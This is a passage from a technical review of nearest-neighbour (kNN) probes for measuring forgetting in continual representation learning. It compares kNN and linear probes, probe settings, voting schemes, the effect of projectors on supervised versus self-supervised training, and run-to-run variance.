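A kNN probe also avoids the choices involved in training a classifier. Caron and colleagues adopted it because linear probing and fine-tuning are sensitive to their settings. Accuracy varied a lot when they changed the learning rate, for example. A kNN probe has no learning rate, stopping rule or random seed, so it gives the same score every time with the same encoder, reference images and settings, apart from any random tie-breaking. Linear probes can give noticeably different scores, as Trivedi and Melwani's two versions did.

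The probe also takes little compute. A sequence of 20 tasks has 210 entries on and below the diagonal of the accuracy matrix, and a task-aware linear probe has to be trained for each one. With kNN, the encoder processes the data once per checkpoint, or 20 times, and the remaining work is comparing vectors. On CIFAR-100, comparing 10,000 test images with 50,000 training images takes 500 million dot products per checkpoint, which is a small job for a graphics processor. For ImageNet, Wu and colleagues needed about 600 megabytes to store all the training images as vectors of 128 numbers, and 20 milliseconds to search them for one test image on a 2018-era processor. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) uses both probes on ImageNet. Its linear layer trains for 100 passes through the data, while its kNN probe, with k = 10, needs no training.

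However, the same test can suit some encoders better than others. Wu and colleagues trained their network to arrange images by cosine similarity, the same measure the probe uses. An encoder trained in another way may hold the same information in a form that works less well with a nearest-neighbour probe.

### What theory guarantees

There is a well-known guarantee for nearest-neighbour classification, which Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967. Let R* be the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve with the given representation, and let C be the number of classes. As the reference set grows without limit, the error rate R of a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour satisfies

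R* ≤ R ≤ R* × [2 − C × R* / (C − 1)]

so it is at most twice the lowest possible error.

An example with two classes, cats and dogs, shows why. With unlimited reference images, the nearest neighbour is practically in the same place as the test image. Suppose 90% of the images in that place are cats. The best classifier always answers "cat" there and is wrong 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of a random image from the same place, so it is wrong if the test image is a cat and the neighbour is a dog (0.9 × 0.1), or the other way round (0.1 × 0.9). These add up to 18%, which matches the formula for R* = 0.1 and C = 2.

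The bound applies only in the limit of infinitely many reference images, and a real reference set is finite. Depending on the data, the error can approach its limit extremely slowly. If images vary in d independent directions, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of reference images. Halving that distance takes four times as many images when d is 2, and 1,024 times as many when d is 10. Split CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and representations often have hundreds of dimensions (though the images may vary along far fewer), so the guarantee is little help in predicting accuracy.

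### A shrunken feature can look like a forgotten one

The distance between two vectors depends mostly on the features that vary most, whether or not those features are related to the labels. Unlike a linear probe, a kNN probe has no weights to adjust, so it can't give a large weight to a feature that varies little.

Suppose the encoder describes each photograph by its brightness and by a feature that is positive for cats and negative for dogs. A third number brings every vector to length 1 but gives no further information about the animal. The probe uses k = 1, with three reference images of cats and three of dogs.

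| | Brightness of reference images | Brightness of test images | Animal feature after task 1 | Animal feature after task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Dogs | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.02 |

After task 1, a test cat with brightness 0.2 has a similarity of 0.995 to the cats with brightness 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.92 to the dog with the same brightness. The probe labels this cat and the other five test images correctly.

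Training on task 2 then makes the animal feature ten times smaller. The same cat now has a similarity of 0.999 to the equally bright dog, while its similarity to the nearest cats is still about 0.995, so the kNN probe labels it a dog. The probe mislabels all six test images in this way, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. A linear probe that checks whether the animal feature is above or below zero gets all six right both before and after task 2.

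The Bayes error is zero at both checkpoints, so Cover and Hart's bound implies perfect accuracy at both if the reference set is large enough. In this example, 20 evenly spaced reference images per animal would be enough. Every test cat would then have a reference cat within 0.02, which is closer than any dog.

Standardising each feature would prevent the problem here. Subtracting the feature's mean over the reference set and dividing by its standard deviation makes the animal feature equally large at both checkpoints, but it also magnifies features that contain only noise. Scaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't prevent the problem, because it leaves the proportions between features unchanged.

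Whether such shrinking counts as forgetting depends on how the encoder will be used. It matters for searching for similar images, but not for training a new head. A simple check is to run a linear probe at the first and last checkpoints as well. If only the kNN score falls, the encoder probably still holds the information in a form the kNN probe can't use.

### The settings that remain

Even the simplest version of kNN requires the experimenter to choose a value for k, and the weighted version also requires a temperature. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues nevertheless describe kNN as having no such settings, called hyperparameters, to tune.

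In *Revisiting Supervision for Continual Representation Learning*, Marczak, Cygert and colleagues (2023) searched over these settings after each task. They tried six values of k from 5 to 200, each with ordinary (Euclidean) distance and with cosine similarity at six temperatures. They reported the best of the resulting 42 probes for each evaluation.

Two other papers use a plain majority vote. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) reports the better result from two values of k, while Niaz, Alper and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation*, report the scores for all five values they tried.

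| Work | Neighbours | Vote | Which result is reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 200 | Weighted, temperature 0.07 | Fixed settings |
| Caron and colleagues | 20 | Weighted | k chosen after a search |
| Marczak and colleagues | 5 to 200 | Several versions | Best of 42 |
| *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* | 10 or 20 | Majority | Better of two |
| Niaz and colleagues | 1 to 20 | Majority | All five |

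The right k depends on how many labelled images each class has. Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022), in *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, tested encoders on several small datasets. One, a dataset of flowers, has 2,040 training images in 102 classes, or 20 per class. With k = 200, at least 180 of the neighbours would belong to the wrong class, so they varied k for these datasets. ImageNet has over 1,200 images per class, so k = 200 doesn't cause this problem there.

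Choosing the best result on the test images makes the score too high, because the winning settings are chosen partly because they happen to suit those images. As a rough estimate, if 42 probes were equally good and made independent errors, the best would score about 2.2 standard errors above its true accuracy on average. With 500 test images and an accuracy near 50%, one standard error is 2.2 points, so the bias would be almost 5 points. In practice, the probes share an encoder and most of their neighbours, so their errors are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the bias would be about 1.5 points for 500 test images and 0.3 points for 10,000.

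Much of this bias cancels in a forgetting score, because it raises the accuracy both before and after training on later tasks. It remains in the average accuracy, and in any comparison between a method that got the search and one that didn't.

Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, avoid the bias by setting aside 20% of the labelled training images for choosing the settings. They use the other 80% as the reference set and use the test images only for the final score. The drawback is a slightly smaller reference set.

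The probe's settings can be fixed once or chosen again at every checkpoint. Fixed settings make the checkpoints directly comparable. But the best k or temperature may change as the representation changes, and a probe with outdated settings would show a loss of accuracy that better settings could recover. Marczak and colleagues found that one fixed choice (k = 20, cosine similarity and a temperature of 0.07) was often among the best in their search, so the difference may be small. Reporting results from both methods would show how large it is in a particular study.

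### Which images, and which layer?

A kNN score depends on the reference set as well as the encoder. A larger set generally contains closer neighbours, so a score computed with 50 labelled images per class is not comparable to one computed with 500. If the reference set changed size during a task sequence, some of the change in accuracy would come from that. The same reference images should therefore be used at every checkpoint.

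The reference images also have to resemble the test images. Niaz and colleagues worked with photographs of cuneiform signs, whose shapes changed over the centuries. In one test, their encoder had to identify Neo-Assyrian signs using Old Babylonian reference images. It scored 5.0%, and an encoder trained on ordinary photographs scored 3.3%. Always guessing the most common Old Babylonian sign would have scored 4.7%. Signs from the two periods often look very different even to people, so these low scores reflect the choice of reference set as much as the quality of the encoders.

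Experimenters must also choose which layer's output to use. During self-supervised training, encoders usually have a few extra layers on top, called a projector, which experimenters discard afterwards. DINO's standard evaluation uses the vector just before the projector, while Wu and colleagues used the final layer's 128 numbers, which their training had arranged by similarity.

Their results with linear classifiers show how much the choice of layer can matter. They compared their method with a split-brain autoencoder, which learns by predicting one part of an image's colour information from another. Both used AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers. On ImageNet, the autoencoder scored 35.4% at the third layer, compared with 31.8% for their method. At the fifth layer, the autoencoder scored 32.8% and their method scored 35.6%.

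Some methods also keep two copies of the network, one being trained and one whose weights are a running average of the first's. Caron and colleagues found that the averaged copy did better throughout training, and *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* reports the same for vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of small patches. Researchers measuring forgetting should test the same copy throughout and state which one they used, because switching would change the score even if the network had learned and forgotten nothing.

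### Which classes take part in the vote?

As with a network's own head, experimenters have to decide which labels the probe can predict. Task-aware evaluation limits the neighbours to reference images from the test image's own task, while task-agnostic evaluation allows neighbours from any task. With 100 classes split evenly into 20 tasks, random guessing scores 20% in the first case and 1% in the second.

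Suppose a later task included wolves, and one reference wolf has a similarity of 0.85 to the test image from the earlier vote. In task-agnostic evaluation, the wolf replaces the more distant cat among the five nearest neighbours. Its relative weight is 1.54, against 1.00 for the remaining cat and 0.78 for the dogs, so the label is "wolf". In task-aware evaluation, the wolf is not a candidate and the label is still "cat".

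In task-aware evaluation, the experimenters should remove the other tasks' images before looking for the k nearest neighbours. If they find the neighbours first and then discard votes from other tasks, some test images may have very few votes or none.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues let the classifier choose only among the classes of one task, so that the test doesn't become harder as the network is trained on more classes. A kNN probe can also keep the test equally hard at every checkpoint, because the reference set can include all 100 classes from the start. Marczak and colleagues do this when they report task-agnostic accuracy on the whole dataset after each task, including tasks the network hasn't been trained on yet.

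The two versions detect different kinds of damage. If later training moves the cats towards the wolves but keeps them apart from the dogs, only task-agnostic accuracy falls. The two scores also have different amounts of room to fall: a task-aware score on five classes that starts at 80% can lose about 60 points before reaching chance, while a task-agnostic score on 100 classes that starts at 50% can lose 49. Dividing the loss by the gain, as relative forgetting does, makes them easier to compare.

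### How do the results compare with linear probes?

The kNN score is usually lower than the linear one, but the gap varies greatly. The table gives accuracies from three papers. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and Barlow Twins and OBoW are self-supervised methods.

| Encoder | Test data | Linear | kNN | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance discrimination | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 80.8% | Wu and colleagues |
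| Split-brain autoencoder, third layer | ImageNet | 35.4% | 8.9% | Wu and colleagues |
| DINO, small vision transformer | ImageNet | 77.0% | 74.5% | Caron and colleagues |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.3% | 67.5% | Caron and colleagues |
| Barlow Twins, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 73.2% | 66.0% | Caron and colleagues |
| OBoW, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 73.8% | 61.9% | Caron and colleagues |
| Masked autoencoder trained on cuneiform | Cuneiform signs | 43.7% | 17.0% | Niaz and colleagues |

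In the first row, kNN does better than the linear classifier, perhaps because that network's training used the same similarity measure as the probe. DINO's gap between the two probes is 2.5 points with a vision transformer and 7.8 points with a ResNet-50, so the gap depends on both the network type and the training method. The two probes can also rank encoders differently. OBoW scores slightly higher than Barlow Twins on the linear probe but about four points lower on kNN.

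(Caron and colleagues' table appears to show no gap at all for supervised networks, with 79.3% in both columns for one and 79.8% in both for the other. But they also give these numbers in the text as the networks' supervised performance, so they may not be separate kNN measurements.)

For a recent masked autoencoder trained on images of cuneiform signs, the linear probe was right more than twice as often as the kNN probe. The model learned by filling in hidden parts of the images, a task that does not directly reward placing two examples of the same sign close together. The choice of k explains little of this gap, since kNN accuracy rose only from 13.7% with one neighbour to 17.0% with 20. Feature scaling may explain part of it, because the linear probe standardised every feature first, while the kNN probe only scaled whole vectors to length 1. Running kNN on the standardised features would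 show how much that contributed.

Earlier work had found that self-supervised encoders struggled on datasets of closely related classes, such as species or car models. The encoders that Gwilliam and Shrivastava tested often did well on such datasets. They suggest this may be because their evaluation with a linear classifier included a standardising step that the earlier one lacked.

With both probes, supervised training did better on some datasets and self-supervised training did better on others. On NABirds, a dataset of 555 kinds of bird, the supervised encoder had a kNN accuracy of 43.3%, compared with 21.1% for DeepCluster, a self-supervised method. On flowers, DeepCluster had a kNN accuracy of 84.8%, compared with 78.0% for the supervised encoder.

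The probes gave slightly different results when Erol and colleagues compared a standard self-supervised training rule with their modified version. For one network on Tiny-ImageNet, linear accuracy was almost the same (30.8% standard, 30.7% modified), but the share of test images whose nearest neighbour had the right label rose from 17.3% to 18.8% with the modified rule. They give no margin of error, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

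For measuring forgetting, it is more important that kNN and linear probes show the same changes over time. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Split MiniImageNet with kNN and found the same trends at lower accuracies. They attributed the lower accuracies to kNN using the representation less well than a trained linear layer does. They kept linear probes in the main text so that readers could compare the results with earlier papers.

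If a task's kNN accuracy at every checkpoint equals α + β × (linear accuracy), with the same α and β throughout, then any drop in linear accuracy is β times as large in kNN accuracy. If β is 0.7, ten points of forgetting become seven. Relative forgetting, a ratio of accuracy differences, stays the same because α cancels in the differences and β cancels in the ratio. Scores in percentage points from the two probes are therefore not interchangeable, even if both probes show the same course of forgetting.

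The assumption can fail when later training changes the scale of features, as in the cat-and-dog example. It can also fail across networks, since no single value of β would fit every encoder in the table. A method can therefore appear to forget less on kNN because its scores were compressed from the start.

The probes also give different accuracies before training. Wu and colleagues tested an untrained network on ImageNet and got 14.1% from a linear classifier on its last convolutional layer, but 3.5% from kNN. Random features are of some use to a classifier that can weight them. Since relative forgetting divides by the gain from training, experimenters have to measure the starting accuracy with the same probe as everything else.

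### Whose labels does the probe use?

Like a linear probe, a kNN probe needs labelled images from the old tasks after every new task, so its score estimates how much accuracy on the old tasks someone with those images could recover. Many continual learning methods exist because the old data may no longer be available, for instance for privacy reasons. Marczak and colleagues acknowledge that they use data from previous tasks to build their classifiers, and explain that they want to study representations, not to propose a way of classifying images in continual learning.

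A system that keeps only the vectors for old images may do much worse, since it can't recompute them when the encoder changes. Marczak and colleagues measured this with a simpler classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the nearest average vector. They trained an ordinary supervised network on CIFAR-10 and then on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.3% with averages saved before training on CIFAR-100, which was 11.3 points lower than with averages recomputed from the old images.

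A kNN probe needs a labelled reference set even when the encoder was trained without labels, as in self-supervised learning, because the probe predicts from the reference labels. If the reference set is the full Split CIFAR-100 training data, all 50,000 images need labels.

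## What has the nearest-neighbour probe shown about training with and without labels?

Because a kNN probe works on any encoder, researchers have used it to test whether networks forget more when trained with labels or without them. They first found that networks trained with labels forget far more, but later experiments with the same kind of probe changed that conclusion.

### Less forgetting without labels

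Madaan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on Split CIFAR-10, Split CIFAR-100 and a split version of Tiny-ImageNet. Some networks learned from labels. Others used SimSiam or Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that makes two altered copies of an image produce the same features while discouraging different features from duplicating one another. These are the kNN results on Split CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs:

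| Training | Average accuracy | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, with labels | 61.08% | 31.23 points |
| One task after another, without labels (SimSiam) | 75.42% | 10.19 points |
| All tasks at once, with labels | 93.89% | |
| All tasks at once, without labels (SimSiam) | 86.31% | |

The forgetting score was 67% lower without labels. Barlow Twins finished at 71.97%, so the advantage did not depend on SimSiam.

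Labels still helped when the network saw all the data together, and they also helped it learn each task in the sequence. With 20 tasks, the identity for peak accuracy gives 61.08 + 0.95 × 31.23 = 90.7% with labels and 85.1% without. However, the network trained with labels then lost about three times as much accuracy as the one trained without them.

The networks trained without labels made 200 passes through each task's data, while those trained with labels made 50. This difference probably did not cause the result. When Marczak and colleagues varied the length of training on a 20-task sequence, longer training made supervised networks worse and self-supervised ones better.

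### LUMP

Madaan and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, LUMP (Lifelong Unsupervised Mixup). It keeps a small store of old images and blends each current image x with a stored image y, pixel by pixel:

blended image = ν × x + (1 − ν) × y

The method draws the weight ν at random between 0 and 1 for each blend. At ν = 0.7, every pixel is 70% current image and 30% old image. The network then trains on the blends with its usual self-supervised rule, which needs no labels for either image. Because the weight keeps changing, the network rarely sees an old image in the same form twice, which should make the stored images harder to memorise.

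Later tests of LUMP gave mixed results. Fini, Turrisi da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Models are Continual Learners*, used linear probes on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks. LUMP beat plain fine-tuning by 3.4 to 3.7 points with each of three self-supervised methods. Zhang, Charlin and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Present and Past in Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used a kNN probe and found that LUMP beat fine-tuning by about two points on twenty tasks (47.7% against 45.6%) but not on five (50.2% against 50.7%).

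Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's batch normalisation with group normalisation, which may explain why LUMP helped less. Batch normalisation rescales features using running averages over recent images, so the averages drift towards the latest task. Group normalisation rescales each image separately. Every method improved after the change, but plain fine-tuning became much more competitive. Some of the benefit that earlier papers credited to protective methods may therefore have come from compensating for batch normalisation.

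### Adding a projector to supervised training

The networks that Madaan and colleagues compared differed in more than their use of labels. SimSiam and Barlow Twins train the encoder through a projector, extra layers that experimenters discard after training, whereas an ordinary supervised network passes the representation straight to a linear head.

Marczak and colleagues separated the two factors by giving supervised networks a projector as well. They placed it between the encoder and the head during training and removed it before running the kNN probe. They trained a ResNet-18 in three runs, without any protection against forgetting. Their comparison also included t-ReX, another supervised method with a projector, and SimCLR, which makes the representations of the two copies of an image more similar to each other and less similar to those of other images.

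| Method | Labels | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet100, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no projector | Yes | 59.8% | 45.3% | 23.1% | 40.4% |
| Supervised with projector | Yes | 65.9% | 61.9% | 47.1% | 62.4% |
| t-ReX | Yes | 69.3% | 59.2% | 50.8% | 59.2% |
| Barlow Twins | No | 76.2% | 54.1% | 40.0% | 57.0% |
| SimCLR | No | 72.4% | 48.9% | 33.4% | 54.7% |

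Supervised training came last in every column without a projector, which agrees with the earlier result. Adding a projector moved it ahead of both self-supervised methods everywhere except CIFAR-10, where Barlow Twins still led by more than ten points. Each CIFAR-10 task has only two classes, so supervised training may do little to make a network learn varied features, with or without a projector.

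The effect also appears when the labels and training rule stay the same and only the projector changes. SupCon, the supervised rule that pulls images of the same class together, scored 23.7% on five-task CIFAR-100 with no projector, 37.7% with a single linear layer, and between 49.4% and 58.1% with three larger designs.

For ordinary supervised training, a purely linear projector barely helped. One block consisting of a linear layer, batch normalisation and a step that sets negative values to zero, followed by an output layer, gave almost the whole benefit, and further blocks added little. Batch normalisation was the most important part of the block. Accuracy was 61.5% with the full block and 53.9% without the normalisation. (This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, who removed batch normalisation from the encoder. Here it belongs to a part that nobody keeps.)

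Supervised networks with a projector still beat Barlow Twins on five-task CIFAR-100 when they trained on about 30% of the images or when 40% of the labels were wrong. On eight other datasets, from food to aircraft, encoders trained on the ImageNet100 sequence averaged 41.9% accuracy with labels and a projector, 36.1% with Barlow Twins, and 23.3% with labels but no projector.

Labels therefore cause the forgetting only when combined with a head attached directly to the encoder, and there is more than one way to avoid it. Learning without Forgetting, which used no projector, raised supervised accuracy on five-task CIFAR-100 from 45.3% to 62.9%. These results don't affect Madaan and colleagues' more modest conclusion that a network can learn a sequence of tasks well without labels.

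### How could a discarded layer protect the encoder?

A head needs very little information to separate five classes. Training rewards a representation that places all the images of a class close together and discards everything else about them, including details that would help to recognise other classes. Marczak and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring how many independent directions account for most of the variation in the representation. In ordinary supervised networks, there were roughly as many of these directions as classes in training.

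With a projector, the encoder can keep varied features because the projector reduces them to what the head needs. Removing the projector then removes the narrowest part of the network. In supervised networks with a projector, the variety of features increased after every task. Resetting the projector to random weights before each task helped slightly, perhaps because the old projector was too specialised for the previous task.

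Fini and colleagues ran a kNN probe on both sides of the projector after five ImageNet100 tasks. Barlow Twins scored 59.1% on the encoder's output and 34.4% on the projector's, and SimCLR scored 54.8% and 40.1%. These results fit the explanation, but final scores alone don't show whether the projector's output lost more accuracy during training or was a poor basis for classification from the start.

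Zhang and colleagues also found that their own method, Osiris, works better with two separate projectors, one for learning the current images and one for preserving old knowledge and telling old images from new ones. With a single shared projector, training on a new task raised accuracy on that task by 2.0 points instead of 4.2, and final accuracy on 20-task CIFAR-100 fell from 50.1% to 47.8%.

However, much of what the projector does may not be protection. Marczak and colleagues ran the same exclusion test as Hess, Verwimp and colleagues. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then on CIFAR-100, and compared their kNN accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of networks trained only on CIFAR-100.

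| Method | After CIFAR-10 | After CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | After CIFAR-100 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no projector | 93.7% | 81.3% | 79.4% |
| Supervised with projector | 93.3% | 88.8% | 84.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 88.8% | 79.1% | 80.8% |

After training on both datasets, the supervised network with a projector leads the one without by 7.5 points. It leads by 5.1 points even when neither network has trained on CIFAR-10, so only the other 2.4 points come from keeping more of what it learned from CIFAR-10. With house numbers from street photographs as the second dataset, the final lead is 33.1 points, of which 29.0 also appear in networks that never trained on CIFAR-10. The projector helps the encoder remember, but its larger effect is that training on the new images produces features that happen to work on the old ones too.

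The same subtraction changes how the self-supervised result looks. Barlow Twins lost 9.7 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.4 for ordinary supervised training, so by the usual score it forgot less. But it finished 1.7 points below a Barlow Twins network that had never trained on CIFAR-10, so retention does not explain its low forgetting score in this test.

Marczak and colleagues traced the deficit to the training settings. Barlow Twins had 500 passes per task at a learning rate of 0.3, while supervised training had 100 passes at 0.025. With the supervised settings, Barlow Twins also kept some benefit from CIFAR-10, but its final accuracy on a long sequence was worse. Madaan and colleagues' networks trained for less time, so they may not have the same deficit. Checking this would require training the networks again on the same sequences with a task left out.

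The projector also has a drawback. In Marczak and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, using saved average vectors instead of recomputed ones lowered accuracy by 11.3 points for an ordinary supervised network. With a projector, accuracy fell by 38.3 points, to only 36.7%. The projector leaves the classes easier to separate but lets the vectors move much further, so it may harm a system that has discarded its old images.

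### Why do two papers report 72% and 40% for the same method?

Madaan et al. and Marczak et al. both fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with Barlow Twins on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, and both used a kNN probe. Madaan et al. report 71.97%, and Marczak et al. report 40.0%.

The main reason is almost certainly the set of classes in the vote. Madaan and colleagues took neighbours only from the training images of the test image's own task, so the probe chose among five classes. Consistent with this, they got 93.89% for joint training with labels, whereas Fini and colleagues got 75.6% for a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-100 at once, with a linear probe that chose among all 100 classes.

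Marczak and colleagues label their charts of accuracy after each task as task-agnostic, but they do not specify the voting method for their main table of results. Their accuracy for SimCLR on five tasks also suggests task-agnostic voting. They report 48.9%, which is closer to the 50.7% that Zhang and colleagues got with task-agnostic voting than to the 72.4% they got with task-aware voting, using the same encoders for both.

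Zhang and colleagues' results also show how much the vote matters on longer sequences. These are for SimCLR with plain fine-tuning on 20-task CIFAR-100:

| Score | Choice of 100 classes | Choice of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 45.6% | 84.4% |
| Mean gain from training on a task | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |
| Forgetting score | 2.9 points | 4.2 points |

The vote alone changes accuracy by 38.8 points, and by 36 to 41 points for the other methods they tested on this sequence. The two Barlow Twins results differ by 32 points, so the vote could account for the whole gap. If the vote changes accuracy as much for Barlow Twins as for SimCLR, Marczak and colleagues' encoder would have scored about 79% with a choice of five classes.

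Other differences between the papers would then have to favour Marczak and colleagues by about seven points, and at least two probably do. They trained for 500 passes per task instead of 200, which helped self-supervised networks in their own tests, and they reported the best of 42 probe settings. Their learning rate was also ten times as high, but the effect of that is harder to predict. Dividing the gap exactly would require scoring one paper's saved encoders both ways.

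The vote makes such a large difference because the probe often picks a class from the wrong task. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate kNN test to predict only which of the 20 tasks an image came from. Its predictions were right 47.2% of the time, hardly more often than the ordinary probe's predictions of the exact class (45.6%), so most of the difficulty is in identifying the task.

Barlow Twins, which trains without labels, beat ordinary supervised training in both nearest-neighbour tests, by 10.9 points in Madaan and colleagues' task-aware test and by 16.9 points in Marczak and colleagues' task-agnostic one.

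Zhang and colleagues' figures also qualify the low forgetting scores of self-supervised networks in general. With a choice of five classes, training on a task raised accuracy on it by only 6.6 points, because earlier tasks had already taught the network most of the features it needed. A later loss of 4.2 points sounds small, but it is nearly two thirds of that gain. (The ratio is rough, since the forgetting score uses the best checkpoint and the two averages cover slightly different tasks.)

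### What changes with a linear probe?

Fini and colleagues studied the same question with linear probes that pick from all the classes. Their method, CaSSLe, keeps a frozen copy of the network from the end of the previous task. It trains a small extra network, the predictor, to reproduce the frozen copy's output from the new network's output. If the predictor succeeds, the new representation still contains the old information, even if the numbers have changed. The predictor trains with the same self-supervised rule as the rest of the network, so there is no new rule to tune.

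On five-task CIFAR-100, CaSSLe raised accuracy from 54.3% to 60.4% with Barlow Twins and from 48.9% to 58.3% with SimCLR. Forgetting was already one point or less without CaSSLe, so it must have helped mainly by letting the network learn more from the sequence of tasks. Joint training reached 70.9% with Barlow Twins and 65.8% with SimCLR.

Their results for plain fine-tuning are less favourable to self-supervised training than the kNN results. BYOL is a self-supervised method that learns to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of the network.

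| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 forgetting | ImageNet100 accuracy | ImageNet100 forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 54.1% | 6.8 points | 63.1% | 5.6 points |
| Barlow Twins | 54.3% | 0.4 points | 63.1% | 10.7 points |
| SimCLR | 48.9% | 1.0 points | 61.5% | 8.1 points |
| BYOL | 52.7% | 0.1 points | 66.0% | 2.9 points |

Supervised training caused the most forgetting on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet100 it caused less than four of the six self-supervised methods that Fini and colleagues tested. Its average accuracy matched that of Barlow Twins on both datasets.

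Marczak and colleagues used Fini and colleagues' code and the same two five-task sequences. They found that ordinary supervised training scored far below training without labels when measured with the kNN probe. On CIFAR-100, Barlow Twins, which trains without labels, scored about the same with either probe (54.3% linear, 54.1% kNN), but supervised training scored 54.1% with the linear probe and 45.3% with kNN. On ImageNet100, supervised training scored 63.1% with the linear probe and 40.4% with kNN.

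Part of the apparent harm from labels may therefore come from the probe. Supervised training may shrink the features that separate old classes, which would lower kNN accuracy more than linear accuracy. Marczak and colleagues also shortened the supervised training and used smaller batches, which confounds the comparison. Running both probes on the same supervised encoders would show how much each factor contributes.

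How the data is divided into tasks also matters. In all the comparisons so far, each task brought new classes. Fini and colleagues also divided ImageNet100 at random, so that every task could contain all 100 classes. Supervised fine-tuning then scored 75.9%, while the best of the six self-supervised methods scored 74.0%. Supervised fine-tuning also scored higher, by 55.9% to 50.6%, on a sequence where the classes stayed the same but the style of image changed from photographs to quick drawings, paintings, sketches, infographics and clip art. Features that separate the classes in the first task of such a sequence are still useful in the last, so training with labels is less likely to discard features the network will need later.

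## How much do results change from run to run, and why?

Madaan et al. and Marczak et al. each averaged their results over three runs. The value of such an average depends on what changed between the runs, and a new seed doesn't change every factor that could affect the results.

| Source of variation | Does a new seed change it? |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Yes, except for any part that starts from the same pretrained network |
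| Order of the training examples | Yes |
| Random alterations of the images | Yes |
| Which old examples the network stores | Yes, if the method picks them at random |
| Which classes form each task | Only if the seed also controls the split |
| Order of the tasks | Only if the seed also controls the order |
| Which images are in the training set | Usually not |
| Which images are in the test set | Usually not |

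A spread "over three seeds" can mean different things in different papers. In van de Ven and colleagues' 2022 comparison, the assignment of classes to tasks changed with each seed. *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a common protocol in which three fixed seeds generate three class sequences. An experimenter who keeps the tasks fixed and changes only the initial weights and the shuffling will probably report a smaller spread, even if the method is no steadier.

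### The test images are a sample

In Split CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, each task has 500 test images. They stand in for all the pictures of those classes that the network might meet, and another 500 would have given a slightly different accuracy. If the network is right with probability p on a randomly chosen image, the standard error (the typical size of this sampling error) for n images is

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n]

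With p = 0.8 and n = 500, this is √(0.16/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points for one task. Averaging over 20 such tasks divides it by √20, giving 0.4 points.

A drop in accuracy has its own sampling error. Suppose accuracy on a task's 500 test images falls from 90% to 80% because the model's answers change from right to wrong on 12% of the images and from wrong to right on 2%. The standard error of the drop is √[(0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10²)/500], or 1.6 points. It would be 2.2 points if the two checkpoints were tested on separate sets of 500 images. Using the same images reduces the error because many of them are easy, or hard, at both checkpoints.

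Rerunning the experiment does not reveal error from the choice of test images, because every run uses the same ones. Suppose that 4% of all pictures of these classes are so odd that the network gets them wrong whatever the seed. A test set of 500 would contain 20 of them on average but could easily contain 25. Every run would then score about one point too low, even if a hundred runs gave nearly the same score.

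The two kinds of variation fit into one equation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes it for language models:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance arises because some questions are harder than others, so the score depends on which questions are in the test. Prediction variance arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Wang counts changing the training seed as one source of it. Averaging over more attempts reduces prediction variance but not data variance. In one of Wang's examples, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, the choice of questions gives each score a standard deviation of 5, so a two-question lead does not reliably show that B is better.

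The formula above estimates data variance from the results on individual images in a single run, so a second test set is unnecessary.

### Lucky seeds in ordinary image training

Several large studies measured seed variation in networks trained on a single dataset. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied five tasks, from classifying images to predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They varied one source of randomness at a time, using 200 seeds for each source.

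Drawing a new sample of the data, which changing the seed usually doesn't do, caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Changing the order of the examples, or searching again for good training settings such as the learning rate, had about the same effect as changing the initial weights. On the three classification tasks, the standard error formula predicted the variation from resampling the data quite well, which suggests that most of this variation came from the limited size of the test set.

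Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% for the worst seed to 90.83% for the best. That 1.82-point gap is about what chance would produce, since 10,000 draws from a normal distribution typically span 7.7 standard deviations, or 1.8 points here. Picard points out that computer vision researchers would widely regard a gap of that size as a real improvement. On ImageNet, with 50 seeds for each of three pretrained networks, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points and the range about 0.5. Runs of the same network shared all their starting weights except those in the last layer, so these figures probably understate the variation.

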